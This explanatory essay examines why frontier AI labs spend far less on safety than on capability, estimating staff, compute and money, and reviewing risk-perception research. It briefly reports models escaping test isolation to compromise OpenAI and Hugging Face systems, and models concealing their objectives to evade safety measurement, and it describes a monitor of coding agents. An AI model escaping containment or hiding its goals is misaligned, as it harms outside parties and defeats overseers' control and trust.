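# How risk perception shapes investment in AI safety relative to capability development

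## What safety spending, capability spending and risk perception mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It draws on the same money, staff and computing power as capability development, the effort to make those systems able to do more. Both happen largely inside the same few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

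The labs speak openly about the dangers of AI. OpenAI said in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, as "potentially catastrophic". Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock market listing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

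AI labs spend far more on capability than on safety. If many AI developers think their technology could cause a catastrophe, why do they spend so little of their budget on preventing one?

People who warn of AI doom may not mean it, and their warnings may be a form of advertising. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype. But even sincere belief doesn't determine how much someone spends on safety. The believer also has to control some money, have a reason to spend it on safety, and be able to do so without losing to a rival who doesn't.

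### Safety investment and capability investment

Safety investment is money, staff and computing power used to prevent a technology from causing serious harm. Capability investment uses the same kinds of resources to make AI systems able to do more.

Computing power, or compute, is the work that specialised chips do to train and run AI models. It is scarce, and labs ration it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, training stronger models and testing better methods, and making those models less likely to cause harm. The uses compete for the same chips. Anthropic described its compute to investors as "a single, fungible pool", so chip time used for safety research cannot also earn revenue or advance the next model.

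Safety's share of compute depends on whether the total includes compute used by customers. Gan's model starts by assuming that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Under that assumption, safety research gets one twentieth of all compute but one eleventh of research compute.

Much safety research deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Safety investment also covers misuse, in which a model follows the instructions of a user who is planning to launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

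Capability and safety research also differ in what they have to demonstrate. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. A capability team can treat a score of 99.9 percent on a test as a success, but a safety team has to worry about the other 0.1 percent, because a hostile user will look for exactly those cases. This probably makes it harder to win support for safety work inside a company, since a new ability is easier to demonstrate than the absence of a harmful one.

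### Where the two overlap

On paper the definitions look clean. In practice a lot of work falls under both of them.

A raw language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to answer questions helpfully and safely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, to follow instructions in this way. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests and then ranked answers that the models produced. They trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model would score highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

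The new models, InstructGPT, were somewhat safer. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, they made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. They gave about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. The contractors also preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to what it costs to run) to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model that people like more and that is a hundredth of the size is a much better product, so it is unclear whether the money spent on it belongs in a safety budget or a product budget.

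Safety researchers have argued about whether RLHF counts as safety research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic took the view that it does. The company divided its own work into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which often make money) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Anthropic also argued that if safety work makes models more valuable, other developers will have a reason to pay for it. That seems right, but developers who pay for safety work for that reason will stop when it no longer makes their models more valuable.

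Safety training can stop helping a model sell when it makes the model less capable. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made models worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax", and they removed much of it by adjusting the method. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports a much larger loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Reasoning training had weakened the models' safety, and the researchers tried to restore it with two sets of safety data. One set reduced average reasoning accuracy by about 7 percent. The other improved safety more but reduced accuracy by about 31 percent.

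*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when this cost is low. Sometimes the same ability is both valuable and dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of skill at writing code, which programmers will pay for and hackers can use.

Security spending is also hard to classify, because it protects outsiders as well as the lab's own servers and secrets, which any company would protect. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Better containment would have protected both companies, and there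 is no obvious way to divide its cost between protecting OpenAI and protecting everyone else.

The damage to Hugging Face is an example of an externality, a harm that one party's activity causes to someone else. The hazard externality is the part of a developer's added danger that falls on others, so the developer leaves it out of its own calculations. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to stop its models from wrecking its own infrastructure, but those reasons get weaker as the damage gets further removed from its own business.

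In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, and checking that ratio requires at least a rough distinction between the two.

Gan's model suggests that disputes over what counts as safety research matter in practice, because overlap with capability research can change how much safety compute a regulator should require. The regulator in the model must fix a lab's compute shares before knowing how safety research will turn out, with 13 possible versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work did nothing for capability, the fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points, at the main budget, of the lowest catastrophe probability that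 an informed regulator could reach with similar rules. Where safety work also advanced capability, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points. Safety compute that speeds up research takes less away from customers than it seems to, and a regulator who knew this would have required more of it. The exact figures depend on a made-up scenario.

No rule settles every borderline case, but a workable test is whether the company would have paid for the work if it cared only about sales. It would have paid for most instruction training, but probably not for a team that looks for signs that a model is hiding its goals. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* defines safety more broadly, as the practice of "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which would include a great deal of ordinary product testing. Any total for safety spending therefore depends a good deal on who decides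 what counts as safety.

### Risk and perceived risk

In its simplest form, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance of one that kills 100 both come to 10 expected deaths.

With AI, the harm in the multiplication can be extremely large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Existential risk is worse still, because it threatens human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose someone thinks even the low end of Amodei's range is a hundred times too high and puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that is still eight million expected deaths.

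Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be. It can differ from the probability of harm multiplied by its size, because people misjudge either one or because they care about things the formula leaves out, such as whether they chose to take the risk. Nuclear power is the classic case of perceived risk exceeding calculated risk. Much of the public came to fear it while many experts were calling it safe.

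People can also underestimate risk. Amodei thinks this is happening with the Hugging Face incident, which is easy to dismiss because nobody got hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks a group of more capable models with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Estimates of the danger will differ greatly depending on whether people judge the incident by the damage or by the models' misalignment.

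The distinction between perceived and actual risk is harder to apply to AI than to car crashes. A researcher can compare what people believe about car crashes with the number of deaths, but there is no such count for AI catastrophes. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent is a perception, though a well-informed one. Gan's main scenario uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan says that such numbers come from risk judgments and are not estimates. So a comparison of perceived with "actual" AI risk usually compares one person's judgment with another's, or with the output of a model that uses judgments as inputs.

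The risk can also change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster. The chance that a lab loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is going on inside, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. This matters for budgets because safety money buys a reduction in risk. A huge danger that no research could reduce would be a poor reason to hire safety researchers, though it might be an excellent reason to stop development.

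### From danger to budget

Before a danger affects a budget, people have to form a judgment of it, and incentives have to make that judgment matter to whoever controls the budget, who may be a chief executive, a government minister or a private donor. That person then has to change the spending. The process can fail at any of these steps.

People's perception of a risk can differ from the actual danger, either because they never notice the danger or because they notice it and dismiss it. With AI, the evidence may become less reliable as the danger grows. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline as a result.

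People also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Nolan thought the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus were perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company about to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same document, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down quite a lot.

Someone can also judge the danger to be serious and still have little incentive to pay for preventing it. One cause is the hazard externality. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case much of the loss would fall on people who had no say in the matter. Another cause is that safety knowledge is often a public good, meaning that everyone can use it once it exists and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lab that publishes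 a way to catch deceptive models bears the full cost of finding it but shares the benefit with its competitors.

Then there is the competition itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of an AI race see it: all sides would be better off holding back together, but each side does better by racing, whatever the others do. (They think this picture is wrong, and that racing is in nobody's interest.)

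Anthropic is a good test of how strong these pressures are because its legal form should weaken them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Even so, Amodei set out a three-step plan for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and committed Anthropic to only the first step, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the speed of progress would wait for coordination across the industry and then between governments. Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

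OpenAI's leaders are in a similar position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A lab's leaders can sincerely believe their warnings and still conclude that spending much more on safety alone, without other labs doing the same, would mostly let someone else take the lead.

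Finally, even when perceived risk leads an organisation to commit money or compute to safety, the resources may not arrive. In 2023 OpenAI, whose leaders had publicly accepted the danger of superintelligence, pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning it. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reporting that the company never honoured the pledge.

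## How much AI companies spend on safety compared with capabilities

No frontier lab appears to publish its safety budget, so outsiders have to estimate it, mostly from the lab's number of safety staff, published safety research, statements about compute and total spending. None of these is a good substitute for the budget. Depending on which figures they use, outsiders can estimate capability spending at less than 100 times safety spending or more than 9,000 times.

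### Staff

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety jobs looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports that about 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ.

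The average covers companies with very different numbers of safety staff. xAI reportedly had two or three and OpenAI about 200, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. It is also unclear whom Olson counted as safety staff. As Mentat points out, alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), content moderation and policy are different jobs, and a company could call any of them safety.

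The numbers are much smaller if we count only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that 40 people worked on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These were intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

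Most of the difference between the two counts of OpenAI's safety staff, 15 and 200, probably comes from the definition or from bad guesses, since the staff is unlikely to have grown thirteenfold between them. Several readers told McAleese that the lab figures looked too small, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that the figures could be too low and that the method misses people who spend only some of their time on safety.

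McAleese also counted 604 technical staff across the field, at 67 active organisations, plus about 500 people working on policy, governance and advocacy. The three big labs had 85 of the 604. The largest technical employer on the list was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

Olson's figure of 11,000 is also flawed because it counts everyone who works at the labs, including salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, analysed the labs' job advertisements and found that sales and related work had grown in about a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Hiring salespeople lowers a lab's safety share even if no researchers move from safety to capabilities. A better count would compare safety researchers with capability researchers, and safety's share would probably be above 3.4 percent.

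AI companies could resolve the uncertainty about how much they spend on safety compared with capabilities by publishing the figures, but they mostly don't, even when asked. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety and sends them a survey. In one question, it asked each company to list its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of technical staff, counting each person once.

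Five companies returned the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but only one gave a headcount for its safety staff. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff. That figure was for product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, and Meta named two teams. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

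OpenAI's safety staff will soon be harder to count. In July 2026, the month the index came out, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president and that Johannes Heidecke, one of the two leaders OpenAI named in the survey, was leaving. The merger might give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or it might make them easier to move onto other work. A headcount would not show which had happened, because there would no longer be a separate safety department to count.

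### Publications

Research output is at least public. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. Finke had Gemini, Google's language model, estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and counted it as safety if that probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its output had changed.

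OpenAI's share was rising, and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Surprisingly, Anthropic's share had clearly fallen. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly left over from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is shaky. When Finke posted the study on a forum, a reader pointed out that it had not covered Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that many of the company's safety posts appear only there. This omission could explain some of the decline. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version. The study also suggests that the decline could have happened because the people who build Anthropic's products started to publish more. Google DeepMind's figure may understate safety's share of its research, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has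 little to do with language models.

A more basic difficulty is that labs keep much of their best capability research secret because it would be valuable to competitors. Another commenter argued that the fraction of frontier model work devoted to safety therefore cannot be determined from public data. That seems right, since a lab could have 95 percent of its researchers working on capabilities and still publish mostly safety papers. A rising share of safety papers might even mean that the lab has become more secretive about its other research.

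The measure is also crude because it uses only titles and counts a short blog post the same as a year of work by 20 people. Finke suggested weighting each item by its number of authors, which would help. The sample is also small, and the 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. The study is reasonable evidence about what the labs choose to talk about, but weak evidence about how they divide their resources.

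### Compute

Compute probably matters more than headcount because labs spend more on it. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.15 billion for personnel, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. A safety team with many researchers but few chips would struggle to run experiments on the newest models.

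In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, but reportedly never delivered it. Because OpenAI's compute was about to grow enormously, the pledge amounted to much less than a fifth of what the company would later have.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard yardstick for AI hardware, at the end of 2023, and about 1.7 million two years later. The fifth that OpenAI pledged to safety would be 20,000 chips if measured against the first figure, which is about 1.2 percent of the second. The pledge may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed, which would make the share larger, but it would still have shrunk to a small part of the total well before the pledge's four years were up.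 A better pledge would promise a percentage of each year's compute, so that the lab had to increase its safety compute as it grew.

No frontier lab, including OpenAI, appears to have published a current figure for how much it spends on safety. The safety-team section of the Future of Life Institute's survey asked about staff but not about compute or money. Labs have commercial reasons not to disclose their spending, since a large safety budget might worry investors and a small one would embarrass a company that warns of human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

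A lab that wanted to publish the figure would have to decide what to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all standard internal uses of AI coding agents. A frontier reasoning model, set to its maximum effort, reads the agents' full conversations and alerts staff to actions that may go against what the user wanted or break company policy. This must use a fair amount of compute, and it clearly makes the agents safer, but OpenAI could just as accurately call it a cost of using coding agents. If OpenAI counted it as safety, its safety compute would rise whenever its engineers used more agents, even if it did no new safety research.

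### Money

Without a published budget, the simplest way to estimate safety spending is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost of each one. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were equivalent to $6.3 billion a year. Mentat estimates that Anthropic has roughly 5,000 employees, which gives about $1.26 million per employee per year. This figure is crude because the headcount is an outside estimate and safety researchers may cost more or less than the average employee.

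Under the narrow definition, safety spending would be about $107 million a year, based on McAleese's figure of 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest number to compare this with is the world's capital spending on AI, the money that goes into chips and data centres. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output and about 9,300 times the safety figure.

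Under the broader definition, Olson's 373 people would cost about $470 million, and the ratio falls to about 2,100 to 1. The ratio is lower only because more people count as safety staff under this definition.

The choice of figure for capabilities spending changes the ratio even more. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At Anthropic's average staff cost, OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff would cost about $250 million, so OpenAI would be spending about 200 times as much on compute as on safety staff.

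Even that estimate leaves out the compute that safety staff use. Suppose they get 1 percent of the $50 billion total, where the 1 percent is made up for illustration. That adds $500 million, twice the cost of the staff themselves, and lowers the ratio to about 66 to 1.

| What counts as safety spending | What it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 85 technical researchers at three labs: $107 million | World capital spending on AI: about $1 trillion | 9,300 to 1 |
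| Cost of 373 safety staff at four labs: $470 million | World capital spending on AI: about $1 trillion | 2,100 to 1 |
| Cost of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI: $250 million | OpenAI's compute: $50 billion | 200 to 1 |
| The same staff plus 1 percent of OpenAI's compute: $750 million | The other 99 percent of OpenAI's compute: $49.5 billion | 66 to 1 |

If safety received 5 percent of compute, the share that Gan's model starts from, the last ratio would be about 17 to 1. Safety's share of compute is therefore the biggest unknown in the calculation. One percent of OpenAI's compute costs as much as employing about 400 people, more than all the safety staff that Olson found at four companies. An estimate of safety spending based on headcount alone could be far too low, and nobody outside the labs could tell.

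The trillion-dollar comparison is the most dramatic but the least informative, because most of that money has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025. OpenAI had around 10 to 15 percent. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and a good part of Meta's goes to choosing which posts and ads people see on Instagram.

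The comparison also mixes costs that cover different lengths of time. A company pays for a data centre up front and uses it for years, while a researcher's annual salary buys one year of work. And because the trillion dollars is mostly hardware and the safety figure includes only staff, any chips that safety researchers use are counted as capabilities spending.

The first of these objections may weaken, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI gives the illustration of two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. If this trend continues, spending on data centres will become a better guide to how much compute the frontier labs use.

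A fair ratio would divide a lab's annual spending on safety by its annual spending on making its models more capable. Both figures would include researchers and research compute, and exclude sales staff and the compute used to serve customers.

Anthropic's accounts provide a reasonable upper bound on its spending on capability research. Of its roughly $17 billion in operating expenses for the first half of 2026, Franzen reports that $3.17 billion went to sales, marketing and partnerships, which should be excluded. Compute and personnel together came to $12.1 billion. Capability research must have cost less than that, since some of the chips and staff were used to serve customers or for safety work, but Franzen's breakdown does not separate these uses. Each percentage point of the $12.1 billion that went to safety would equal $121 million over the six months.

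Older industries don't offer an easy benchmark, because it is also hard to say which of their spending counts as safety. An airliner's safety depends on its design, its maintenance and the training of its pilots, and an airline would have to pay for much of this anyway to stay in business. Safety's share of an airline's costs would depend on how much of the maintenance bill an accountant counted as safety spending.

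It is fairly clear that AI companies spend more on capabilities than on safety, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. To spend equally on both, OpenAI would need to put tens of billions of dollars a year into safety, and there is no sign that it spends close to that. Staff counts are consistent with safety getting a few percent of research spending, but a lab's share could be well above or below that without outsiders noticing.

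### Whether the gap is growing

The gap between spending on capabilities and spending on safety is almost certainly widening in absolute terms. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025.

The number of people working on safety has grown much more slowly. McAleese estimated that technical safety staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, or 26 percent a year. A curve fitted to all the years since 2010 gives 21 percent.

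These growth rates have errors in both directions. The 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list left out, so some of the doubling comes from better counting. But the curve is drawn as if every organisation had been its present size since it was founded. For example, it puts 30 safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, which makes later growth look slower than it was. One reader, who compared McAleese's curve with data on capability researchers, estimated that the capability field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If that is right, the number of safety researchers has been falling behind the number of capability researchers, though much more slowly than a comparison of safety salaries with spending on data centres would suggest.

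Safety's share of compute could have risen or fallen. If OpenAI gave 1 percent of its compute to safety research in both 2025 and 2026, its spending on safety compute would have tripled along with the rest of its compute spending. A headcount would not have shown this increase or a cut in safety's share from 2 percent to 1 percent.

Anthropic's contracts suggest it will spend much more on compute in the coming years. Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Franzen reports that one equipment lease will cost about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. But 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them have made no long-term commitment.

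Anthropic can use those chips for safety research, but a company with fixed bills that large and no guaranteed future revenue will be under pressure to use most of them for work that makes money.

Hiring will put similar pressure on the share of staff working on safety. According to Mentat, news came out three days after Olson's column appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. To keep the same share of its staff on safety, OpenAI would have to hire nearly 200 more safety people within the year.

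## How people judge the danger of a technology that has rarely failed

The simplest explanation for the gap between safety and capability spending would be that the people who control the money don't think AI is very dangerous. To test that, we need to know how people judge danger.

AI has no record of catastrophes to judge it by. Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1970s, when it had killed very few people but could in principle kill a great many. The public and the experts disagreed sharply about how dangerous it was, and psychologists began to study why.

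### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. He assumed that any risk society tolerated must be acceptable, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as drivers do. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein thought it better to ask people directly.

For a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands. The list included bicycles, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some participants scored the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item twenty times as risky got 200. Other participants scored the benefits in the same way.

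Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Six measured whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether the people exposed understand the risk, whether scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it, and whether it is new. The others measured whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

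The nine scales overlapped a lot. For example, hazards that people thought could kill many at once also tended to score high on dread and fatality. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the nine scales to two factors. A hazard scores high on the first factor, also called dread, if it seems catastrophic, fatal and frightening. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits to this factor. A hazard scores high on the second factor, the unknown, if it is new, its harm is delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

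Nuclear power scored high on both. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic compared how different groups had ranked the 30 items. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of professional risk assessors put it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays 7th, well above the League members' ranking of 22nd. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year quite closely, unlike the public's.

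League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list when Slovic's group asked them to estimate deaths in an average year. They were worried about an unusually deadly year. That worry is sensible for a technology that fails rarely but could fail very badly, and an annual death count is a poor guide to that risk. One weakness of the comparison with experts is that it included only 15 of them.

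In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, after excluding eight others who hadn't read the instructions. Nuclear power's average risk score was 64, below handguns (77) but above smoking (56) and motor vehicles (50). The order of the 30 risks had hardly changed since 1978. The same two factors still explained the ratings, though dread had become more influential.

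However, greater dread didn't consistently lead people to demand more safety. Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked how much safer each item would have to become before its risk was acceptable. People who had judged the risks wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer, but they wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer and skiing 12 times safer. The skiing figure may come from a few people who typed very large numbers, since participants earned $3 for about 90 minutes and some were probably tired by then. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that the most dreaded risks attract the most safety spending.

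AI's position on the two factors probably depends on what people imagine when they rate it. An AI system that escapes human control sounds catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on everyone, which would put it near nuclear power on dread. It might score even higher on the unknown factor, since the harm is new and the developers themselves say they don't fully understand their models. But "AI" also means a chatbot that helps with homework, which people use voluntarily and without much fear. An average rating for "AI" wouldn't describe either kind of system very well.

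### Vivid examples

Dread and the unknown describe which risks bother people, but they don't explain how people estimate how likely a risk is. One proposed shortcut is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples.

In a classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked for the annual deaths from 40 other causes. The group's typical estimate was 688 for tornadoes, which killed about 90 people a year, and 2,138 for diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000. The group also thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many.

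Some of the error came from a general tendency to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. But estimates for tornadoes and floods were too high even after accounting for that tendency, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed. The local paper they studied ran 9.6 times as many reports of homicides as of suicides, even though suicide was more common.

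Biased news coverage may not distort people's judgments of risk, although psychology textbooks commonly teach that it does. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data along with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants clearly overestimated them. The combined data suggested that people don't overestimate dramatic risks any more than undramatic ones. Further analysis suggests that people rely more on deaths among people they know than on deaths in the news.

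If people judge danger by what has happened to those they know, they will put the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly zero, however many alarming headlines they read, because nobody has a friend or relative who died in one. On the textbook account, headlines and films about rogue machines should push the estimate up. The research can't settle which effect is stronger for AI, because all of it concerns causes of death that already appear in the statistics.

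### Good things seem safe

Risk and benefit often go together in practice, because people rarely tolerate a technology that is both dangerous and useless. But Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who think a technology is highly beneficial tend to think its risk is low, and that this link depends on how they feel about the technology overall.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed an explanation for why people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. They suggested that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the thing, which they called the affect heuristic. The inverse relationship got stronger when they put people under time pressure, which leaves less room for careful analysis.

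They also tested whether changing people's judgment of risk would change their judgment of benefit, and vice versa. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated that test with 1,552 people in the US and UK. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a short text about each one and rated its risks and benefits again. Depending on the group, the text said either that the risk was high or low, or that the benefit was high or low.

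Each text described only a technology's risks or only its benefits, but participants' ratings of the other mostly changed too. Reading that a technology was risky made them think it was less beneficial, and reading that it was beneficial made them think it was less risky. However, reading that the benefits were low didn't make them think the risks were higher. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original proves that feelings caused these changes. People might reason that a risky technology is badly designed, and expect less from it.

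This result matters for AI safety budgets because people who work on AI capabilities presumably tend to think that AI will do a lot of good. If they judge risk the way these participants did, their enthusiasm will lower their estimate of the danger even if they learn nothing new about it. This doesn't happen to everyone. Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI but has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

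### When the probability stops mattering

Expected harm is proportional to probability, so a 99 percent chance of something bad should bother people about 99 times as much as a 1 percent chance. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that strong emotions can make people almost entirely ignore such differences in probability, which they call probability neglect.

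In one experiment, people imagined taking part in a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. Probability made a big difference when the threat was a $20 penalty instead. People would then pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance as a 1 percent chance, though that is still well short of 99 times as much.

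Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Harvard students who read a bland description offered an average of $59 to remove a risk of one in a million and $241 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. Other students, who read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, offered $211 and $250, so the tenfold difference in risk made little difference to their offers. The groups were tiny, some with as few as 13 people, and the payments were hypothetical.

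Fear of an electric shock may distort how people weigh probabilities in hypothetical questions more than in real choices. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks, and they weighted probabilities much as people do when they stand to lose money.

People also handle small probabilities poorly when they feel no strong emotion. Sunstein (2002) cites a study in which people offered to pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Sunstein suggests that people tend to classify situations as "safe" or "unsafe" without asking how unsafe. They ignore a risk they classify as safe, but once they see it as unsafe, they may demand that the government act even if the danger remains very unlikely.

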